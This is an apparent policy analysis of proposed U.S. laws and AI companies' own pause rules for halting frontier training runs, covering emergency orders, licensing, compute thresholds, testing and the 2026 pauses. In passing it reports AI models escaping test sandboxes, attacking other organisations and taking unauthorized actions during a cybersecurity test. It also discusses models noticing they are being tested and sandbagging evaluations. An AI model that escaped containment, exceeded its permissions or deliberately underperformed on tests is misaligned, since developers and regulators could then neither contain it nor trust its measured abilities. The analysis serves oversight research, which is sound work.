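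One of the six, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, then sought to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, August 2026). A containment duty would suit the Hugging Face case better than a rule on releases, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved. An inspector could also test compliance by checking whether a program inside the test environment can reach the internet. A developer that trained its models on hacking tasks might have to build an isolated network before continuing.

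Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is detailed enough to check how it would apply to a training run.

### A framework with no rule on training

FRONTIER's main duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those that over the past three years have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer would have to explain how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects unreleased weights, and uses the test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The framework would not have to cover decisions about whether to start or continue training.

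A developer could therefore comply fully with a framework that never mentions pausing a run. The Commerce Department might be able to change that, because the bill tells a new Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover the listed items "at a minimum". An Under Secretary could read those words as permission to require a rule on pausing runs. Developers would probably challenge that requirement in court, and could point out that Congress listed release and internal use but left training out.

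If a developer did write a pause rule into its framework, FRONTIER would make the rule harder to ignore than California's SB 53 does. The Attorney General could seek an injunction ordering the developer to comply and fines of up to $1 million a day. But, as in California, the developer could drop the rule and publish its reasons within 30 days.

Another provision imposes only a paperwork condition, though the bill words it as a ban on unlicensed development. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for having no statement is $10,000 a day, which would come to $1 million over a 100-day training run costing $500 million.

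### Auditors who can recommend but not forbid

Each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. These organizations would be private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department.

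A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that could permit a great deal. If a verifier expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 percent, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the model would pass on a simple comparison. But the bill does not require verifiers to put everything in dollars, and a cautious verifier might refuse to weigh such a disaster against ordinary profits.

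A critical report would start the following exchange:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrective actions it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

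Training can continue throughout. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the responses, but its list of penalties does not mention rejecting the verifier's advice. The rules for verifiers also cover cases where a developer does not follow that advice. A verifier normally loses its license if a model it has approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out.

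However, one line in the bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Because the line appears among the rules for verifiers, it may refer only to correcting a verifier's faults. If it also applies to developers, the Commerce Department could make some recommendations compulsory.

The timing also favors the developer. A verifier must report at least every six months, so a 100-day run could start and finish between two reports. The verifier could report more often, and it would have 7 days to file a supplemental report after deciding that its earlier approval no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and in practice its power to stop a run would come from that alert.

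Supporters of private verifiers have a good argument against having the government simply run the tests itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests do not exist yet. A few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate, and a licensed industry would attract money and talent to the problem. This is a strong argument for paying more people to study dangerous models, but it weakens the case for relying on their approval, because a verifier without adequate tests cannot say when it has done enough to call a model safe.

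### Suspending work under FRONTIER

Section 8 is the part of FRONTIER that would affect training most directly. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before doing so, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger were too pressing, the Secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing.

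| Days after the order arrives | Latest date for each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | The developer can ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could shorten this by asking for a hearing at once, because the provisional order also lapses a week after the decision. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. At the hearing, the government must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. An official chosen by the Secretary may preside.

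No court can review the provisional order while it is in force, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order stays in effect unless the judge pauses it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. An order that lasted the full 135 days would be longer than a 100-day training run and, at $5 million a day for idle hardware, would cost the developer $675 million.

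The Secretary could also write a narrower order, much like a partial clinical hold. The bill allows restrictions on certain people or purposes, or restrictions that apply only while specified safeguards are missing. For example, an order could forbid training on any cluster connected to the internet, and the developer could resume training once it had disconnected its cluster.

An order would be difficult to escape. It binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and joins in the forbidden work, possibly including a cloud provider. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers altered versions of the model. It also covers any later model trained largely on the original's weights or outputs, so a developer could not start again by training a new model to imitate the suspended one.

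A company earning over $100 million a day might be willing to pay the maximum fine of $10 million per violation per day. But an order would still bind it, because a judge must require compliance once the government shows a violation, and anyone who willfully breaks an order or directs others to do so risks up to 10 years in prison.

An emergency order is still weaker than a clinical hold, because missing information alone would not justify it. If Commerce officials could not tell whether a half-trained model was dangerous, they could order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, but training would continue in the meantime.

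### The gap below 10^26 operations

FRONTIER defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run that has not yet used that much compute has arguably not produced a frontier model, so the Secretary may have nothing to suspend.

The length of the gap depends on the size of the run. If a developer plans to use m × 10^26 operations over T days at a steady rate, the model crosses the threshold on day

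T / m.

| Planned size of a 100-day run | Day on which it crosses 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10^26 operations | 80 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 25 |
| 10^27 | 10 |

So the largest runs would spend little time in the gap, which is fortunate because they are the most likely to produce new abilities. A run only slightly above the threshold would be out of reach for most of its length.

The government could reasonably point out that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has merely "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that section 8 covers "development", which would mean little if it began only when most of the work was over. A judge could accept that. But the developer could point out that the definitions cover only models "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, so an unfinished model that nobody has used might not qualify, even above 10^26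 operations. Congress could settle both points by covering any run that a developer expects to cross the threshold.

The rule on later models avoids the gap in some cases because it applies to "any model" trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, with no minimum amount of compute. If the Secretary had already suspended a model, the order could cover a small successor on its first day of training.

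The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, as *K2-Horizon* shows, so a threshold that can only be raised will probably miss more capable models each year.

### Can a risk be imminent before the model is finished?

FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. A present chance of disaster therefore qualifies even if the disaster itself is some way off. This is looser than ordinary speech, in which an imminent disaster is one about to happen. A model halfway through training on a closed cluster would seldom meet that ordinary standard.

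The disaster would have to be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model would also have to contribute in one of several ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The developer in the earlier example discovers on day 60 of a 100-day run that its model can break into well-defended networks without help. If the run will use 4 × 10^26 operations, it crossed the threshold on day 25. The bill counts risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it. The Secretary could therefore make a fairly good case that continuing the run presents a material risk now if the model is practicing on tasks that give it internet access, or if criminals could penetrate the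 cluster that holds its weights. If the cluster is isolated and well guarded, the case is much weaker, because the developer could argue that the danger will arise only if it releases the model, and that the Secretary can act then.

A judge might also expect the word "imminent" to exclude some risks. If every foreseeable chance of a disaster counted as imminent, the Secretary could suspend almost any powerful model, and Congress would have had no reason to include the word. The government's case would be strongest if it could cite a specific event, such as a model trying to escape its test environment.

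FRONTIER would help the government learn of such events by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of the weights, loss of control over a model, and certain attempts by a model to deceive its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that most of these categories require no actual harm, and interprets them as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. It also observes that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would very likely have been reportable, but an order to suspend the model would have required evidence that its next attack could be catastrophic.

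The Secretary also never has to issue an order, and training continues if none comes.

### Should the government have to ask a court first?

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Evaluators would not need licenses. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. The backlash also concerned a clause that would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that clause.

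Under FRONTIER, a developer would have to stop work before the dispute is argued, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a training run continue until a judge has ruled. If the developer found a dangerous ability on day 60 and the judge spent a month on the case, the run could reach day 90, by which time the developer would have most of what it wanted from it.

The argument for making officials go to court first is that they can abuse a power to stop a company's work. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 give this argument some support. The Commerce Department imposed them by letter after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A government that can improvise such a measure could also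 use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked or to favor that company's rivals.

FRONTIER addresses that worry differently, by making section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken mainly for that reason would be unenforceable. Developers would get deadlines, written reasons and eventually review by a judge, which they can't count on when officials make informal requests. Officials could avoid these requirements by claiming another motive, such as keeping a model away from foreign buyers. Still, this seems a better compromise than Anthropic's, because the government could act within a day but would have to justify its action within weeks.

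### Testing or approval before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is simpler. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Energy Department would test the most advanced systems, and developers would have to take part before anyone used their systems in interstate or foreign commerce. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) reports that the department would have 90 days to set up the program and that developers that did not comply would owe at least $1 million a day. Because that figure is a minimum, whereas FRONTIER's fines are capped, a court could in principle impose a fine large enough to do a developer real financial harm.

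The condition, however, is to take part in the tests. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions about oversight (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for this and for taking seriously the possibility of AI far more capable than people. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction. The program would not itself have been a training rule, though it might have produced the evidence that one needs.

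Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had argued in September that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He favored placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

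MONITOR would bind releases tightly, because a developer could not release a model without the regulator's explicit approval. It would affect training only indirectly. A developer that expected a refusal might skip reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, but it would have less reason to if internal use alone justified the model's cost.

The White House has meanwhile kept relying on its voluntary framework, which critics regard as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues report that, in the latest step, the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. A developer can meet that deadline by signing a contract. Whether that contract changes any training run will depend on what the auditors may examine and what happens if they object.

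### SAFE's limits on the pace of development

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft soon afterward. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use removes the main weakness of a release rule if the developer must also wait for a satisfactory result.

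The draft's most unusual provision is aimed at development itself. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to specify and adhere to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input. Suppose a developer's last model used 4 × 10^26 operations and the limit allowed it to double its largest run each year. If it had planned to use 2 × 10^27 operations next year, it would have to cut the run by 60 percent, to 8 × 10^26, or wait. Allowed compute after t years would be

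4 × 10^26 × 2^t,

which reaches 2 × 10^27 after about 2.3 years. That is plainly a binding condition, and a regulator could check it from the cluster's records without judging whether any model was dangerous.

A limit on inputs would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less compute. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but would be harder to obey, because a developer often learns how much a model has improved only after training it. It would require regular tests during the run and a rule for what to do if scores rose too fast. The wording also leaves open who sets the limits. If developers "specify" their own and CAISI must accept them, the provision will have the same weakness as frameworks that developers write for themselves. If CAISI can reject a limit as too generous, it will have more influence over the pace of training than any other American regulator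 has had.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues believe would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule could change how a company trains its next model, since people would have to stay involved in work that AI could otherwise do alone. But the oversight could also become a formality. An employee could approve 500 experiments a day without reading them and still satisfy a careless inspector. QinetiQ similarly signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

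The sponsors argue that companies should not police themselves. Jacobs cites models that escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, argues more modestly that developers should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before wide use. Opponents can reply that a speed limit would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as dangers, and would restrain American companies while foreign ones caught up. That objection is strong against a permanent limit but weaker against a temporary one that CAISI could relax as its tests improved.

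Most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it passed, which is long enough for a developer to complete five consecutive 100-day training runs. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the bill would resemble FRONTIER.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

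| Measure | What could stop a developer | When it could apply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing to take part in federal tests | Before release | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An emergency order | During training, probably only above 10^26 operations | Went to two House committees in July; Trahan has since revised it |
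| Anthropic's draft | A court's finding of imminent risk | After the court rules | The company promised changes in October |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Before release | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | An emergency order, failed federal tests or a limit on growth | During development | House discussion draft |
| White House framework | Nothing in the order itself | Before release | In effect and voluntary |

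The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July bill still barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, defended uniform standards as better than "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, so California could bring back SB 1047's security duties even if Congress passed one of them.

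### Taking a license away

FRONTIER requires the Secretary to lift an emergency order as soon as the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use the order to punish a developer for a past offense. If Congress required a license for training, a regulator could go further and revoke the license.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 already requires a federal agency to give a license holder written notice of its violation and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking the license. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The holder may also be entitled to a hearing. The statute and the Constitution's guarantee of due process determine how much of a hearing the holder gets before losing the license. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told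 judges to decide what due process requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake, and the government's interest in acting without more procedure.

Giving a license holder time to comply makes sense for a reactor with a broken pump, which the owner can repair, but it works badly for training, because a developer given 30 days to correct an unlawful run might use them to finish it. A training license would need to require that work stop while the holder fixes the problem. The license should also say what counts as a fix, since a developer that has trained past a limit cannot undo the training, though it could delete the latest weights and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

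Under the same act, a license for an activity "of a continuing nature" stays valid past its expiry date if the holder applies for renewal on time and the agency has not yet decided. A developer could argue that training is such an activity. If that argument succeeded, a regulator's delay in deciding would extend the license. Congress could prevent this by stating in the new law that a training license ends on its expiry date even if a renewal application is pending.

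FRONTIER's revocation rules concern verifiers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license after finding, for instance, that the verifier is no longer independent of the industry or that its methods are out of date. Revocation is less certain than "must" suggests, because the Under Secretary decides whether to make the finding. If only two verifiers existed and one served half the industry, revoking its license would leave several developers without the reviewer that the law requires, so an official would be tempted to find that its methods were still adequate.

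A regulator would have even more reason to hesitate before revoking a large developer's license. The company would probably fight the case as long as it could, as Covis did over Makena. Revocation could also cut off services that customers depended on, and end the regulator's right to inspect a company that still held its models' weights.

Developers would take this reluctance into account. Suppose losing its license would be as bad for a company as losing 1,000 days of training progress, but the company sees only a 1 percent chance that the regulator would revoke it. The expected loss is 10 days. A 60-day suspension is a far milder penalty, but if it has a 30 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 18 days. Suspension would be even easier to use if each license covered a single training run, since the regulator could stop that run without affecting the company's customers.

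## Company pause rules: what happened when AI developers set their own conditions

No government has yet stopped a training run because of what the model could do. The closest evidence comes from AI companies that set their own conditions for stopping. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice and several American laws and bills build on these frameworks.

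Under a framework's pause rule, the developer tests the model at a checkpoint and compares the result with a capability threshold. The threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model has reached it, the developer must have a particular safeguard in place, such as security that would keep criminals from copying the weights. If the safeguard is missing, the developer must halt work until it is ready.

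Company pause rules have much the same form as a nuclear reactor's limiting conditions, except that a reactor's owner cannot rewrite those conditions alone. A developer that builds its safeguards before reaching a threshold never has to pause, so the threshold also works as a deadline for security work.

### Which thresholds apply during training

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can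 reverse the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly concerns release. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company must review a safety case before launching it. For abilities that could speed up AI research, it also reviews large-scale internal use. The framework recommends security levels for the model's weights, which matter during training, but sets no automatic halt if the security is late. The first version, from May 2024, came closer to an automatic halt by saying that the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready. Internal councils make these decisions.

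Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest rule on training. Under the 2024 version, the company would pause pre-training if the new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not in place. But Anthropic itself decided when a model needed stronger security, and it could change what that security had to include. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it weakened its next security standard by narrowing the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. It then applied that standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was capable enough to require it.

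### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy's hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress toward them, according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in a TIME interview that Futurism quotes. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, dangerous models arrive at nearly the same time from companies that take less care. The developer that stopped also loses money, staff and influence over the rest of the industry. This is a good argument against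 relying on one company's promise and for a license, because a regulator could hold every American developer to the same threshold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now only has to make a safety argument that convinces itself: "They decide what is a good argument." On this reading, the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitment about releases, even if Anthropic follows it fully. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the revision effectively preserves the policy's original goals. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody can list every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign that Anthropic could not state any.

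The critics have the stronger case, at least on whether the policy still constrains Anthropic. The company already had strong competitors when it published the first version in 2023, and a promise to pause would put it at a disadvantage only if they kept going. Kaplan may be right that keeping the promise would have done no good, but then the promise should not have reassured anyone.

### The pauses of summer 2026

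In early August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that Astra had proved much better at cybersecurity tasks and might be able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and expand its work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company paused some training for two weeks.

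This is the clearest public case of a capability threshold contributing to a halt in training. OpenAI acted when Astra "may" have crossed the threshold, as a cautious rule would require. But the break-in had happened only weeks before, so it is hard to know whether the threshold alone would have been enough to halt training. OpenAI also decided what to pause, for how long, and when its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by September 1 the company was preparing a broad release in which only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full hacking ability.

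Days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the company's training was probably on hold when it said it did not need to slow down, and outsiders had no way of knowing.

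The pauses covered some training environments, the settings in which models practice tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a model. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and also gave pre-training researchers security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could finish this work. Those criteria are the most useful part of the case for a regulator because they tied the end of the work to a result instead of a date.

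Both companies had years of experience with capability thresholds, which are supposed to make a developer stop training before an incident occurs, yet both stopped only after their models had acted outside their test environments. An incident is easier to act on than a test score because nobody can dispute that the model would behave that way in practice.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

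No published threshold required Anthropic to hold off on the run. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it then had, and it did not start the run without them. A security condition for a computing cluster would work the same way, except that Anthropic set this standard itself, judges whether it has met it, and could begin in January regardless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though it adds that Anthropic would stop if the company no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That promise depends on the company's belief, and no test result would trigger it.

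Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not regard six weeks as a disaster, though the delay may still have set Anthropic back.

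### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The group's model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into AI with improvements in how well developers use it. It then asks how much effective compute certain milestones require. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To locate that point, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a method based on uplift, u, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI's help. They estimate how long the quantity

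u − 1

takes to double and extend the trend until u reaches the level expected of an automated coder. If engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast, for example, u − 1 would be 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, and they would work five times as fast.

Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. By November the group believed this loop was well under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

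Most of this loop continues when a company holds back one pre-training run. Researchers can still use the company's existing AI to help them test new algorithms, train smaller models and improve the ones they have. They can then apply what they learned to the large run when it starts. A 42-day delay that postpones dangerous abilities by only 2 to 3 days has lost about 95 percent of its effect.

Other measures do much better in the group's estimates:

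| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Every new model waits 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
| Research to make models more capable gets at most 15 percent of compute | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very rapidly |

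The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's delay, which happens once, while the waiting periods apply to one model after another. Even so, a wait holds back the tool that would speed up the next round of research. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to calculate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and 14-day waits by 37. They considered even this too little, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind.

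The fourth measure would limit the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent, and raises the share used for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. The chips would keep earning money, so the change would cost far less than leaving them idle. The disclosures would also help determine whether a company had paused or was just between training runs.

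These estimates are uncertain. Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low, and the other medians come from wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's result is not independent confirmation, because it rests on the same model. The forecasters also want AI development to slow down much more than Amodei does, which gives them some reason to find the delay inadequate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since a company can lose its place to a rival without delaying the technology much.

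A license condition that stopped one large run but left research free would probably have a similarly small effect on when dangerous abilities arrived. It would still be binding, because the run would start late. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on the condition's purpose. Six weeks of security work could protect the next model's weights from theft even if dangerous abilities arrived only two days later than they otherwise would have. A condition meant to gain time for safety research would also have to cover internal use and the experiments that take up most research compute.

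### Whether a test score could carry legal weight

Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training when a model crosses a capability threshold without comparable improvements in safety and security. A developer facing such an order would dispute the test, and could do so in several ways.

A model's test score depends partly on chance. Under the invented safety limit from the reactor comparison, training must stop if the model completes more than 30 percent of a set of network-intrusion tasks, or more than 15 tasks on a 50-task test. A model that can do 35 percent of such tasks in general should exceed the limit, but about 28 percent of the time it would complete 15 or fewer by chance. If the developer could run the test three times on fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the model would pass 63 percent of the time.

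The law could require the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's true success rate is below 30 percent, so that noise in the test results counts against the developer. On a 50-task test, the developer would meet this requirement only if the model completed 9 tasks or fewer. The table compares the rules, assuming that success on one task does not affect the chance of success on another.

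| Rule | A 35 percent model passes | A 15 percent model has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, stop above 15 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 50 tasks, stop above 9 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 500 tasks, stop above 132 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

The second rule catches nearly every model that is over the limit, but it also stops a fifth of the much weaker ones. The third avoids stopping most of those weaker models. A developer under the second rule would therefore have a reason to pay for a larger test, whereas under the first it would benefit from a small one. The required level of confidence also determines the safety margin, so nobody has to pick the margin arbitrarily.

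A larger test doesn't correct scores that are all too low for the same reason. Testers may give a model poor tools or too little time, in which case a more patient criminal could get better results from it. The developer usually knows best how to bring out a model's abilities, but it has the least incentive to do so when a high score would stop its training run.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in one set of automated tests. An Anthropic risk report has separate sections on this awareness and on whether sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly, could distort the company's picture of a model. If a model did poorly on purpose, testing it on 500 tasks would give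 a precise but wrong estimate of its ability. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning or internal workings, but no method yet rules it out.

A test score can also go out of date, because later training and better tools can bring out abilities that the tested checkpoint did not show. A regulator could treat a result as valid only for the system tested and require a new test after any substantial change, much as pathogen laboratories need approval for new research plans.

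OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity is attractive for a legal limit because developers can measure it continuously during pre-training and forecast it fairly well. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game it. A model that gave words containing the letter Z almost no chance of appearing could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. The measure also misses improvements made after pre-training, as Pachocki acknowledges.

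Outside testers would address some of these problems, particularly if they worked inside the company. Amodei proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see which tools the company used in a test, how many times it ran the test and whether it left out any results. They could also notice a missing safeguard without measuring the model's abilities. But they would need the right to report to the regulator without the company's permission, or their objections could stay inside the company.

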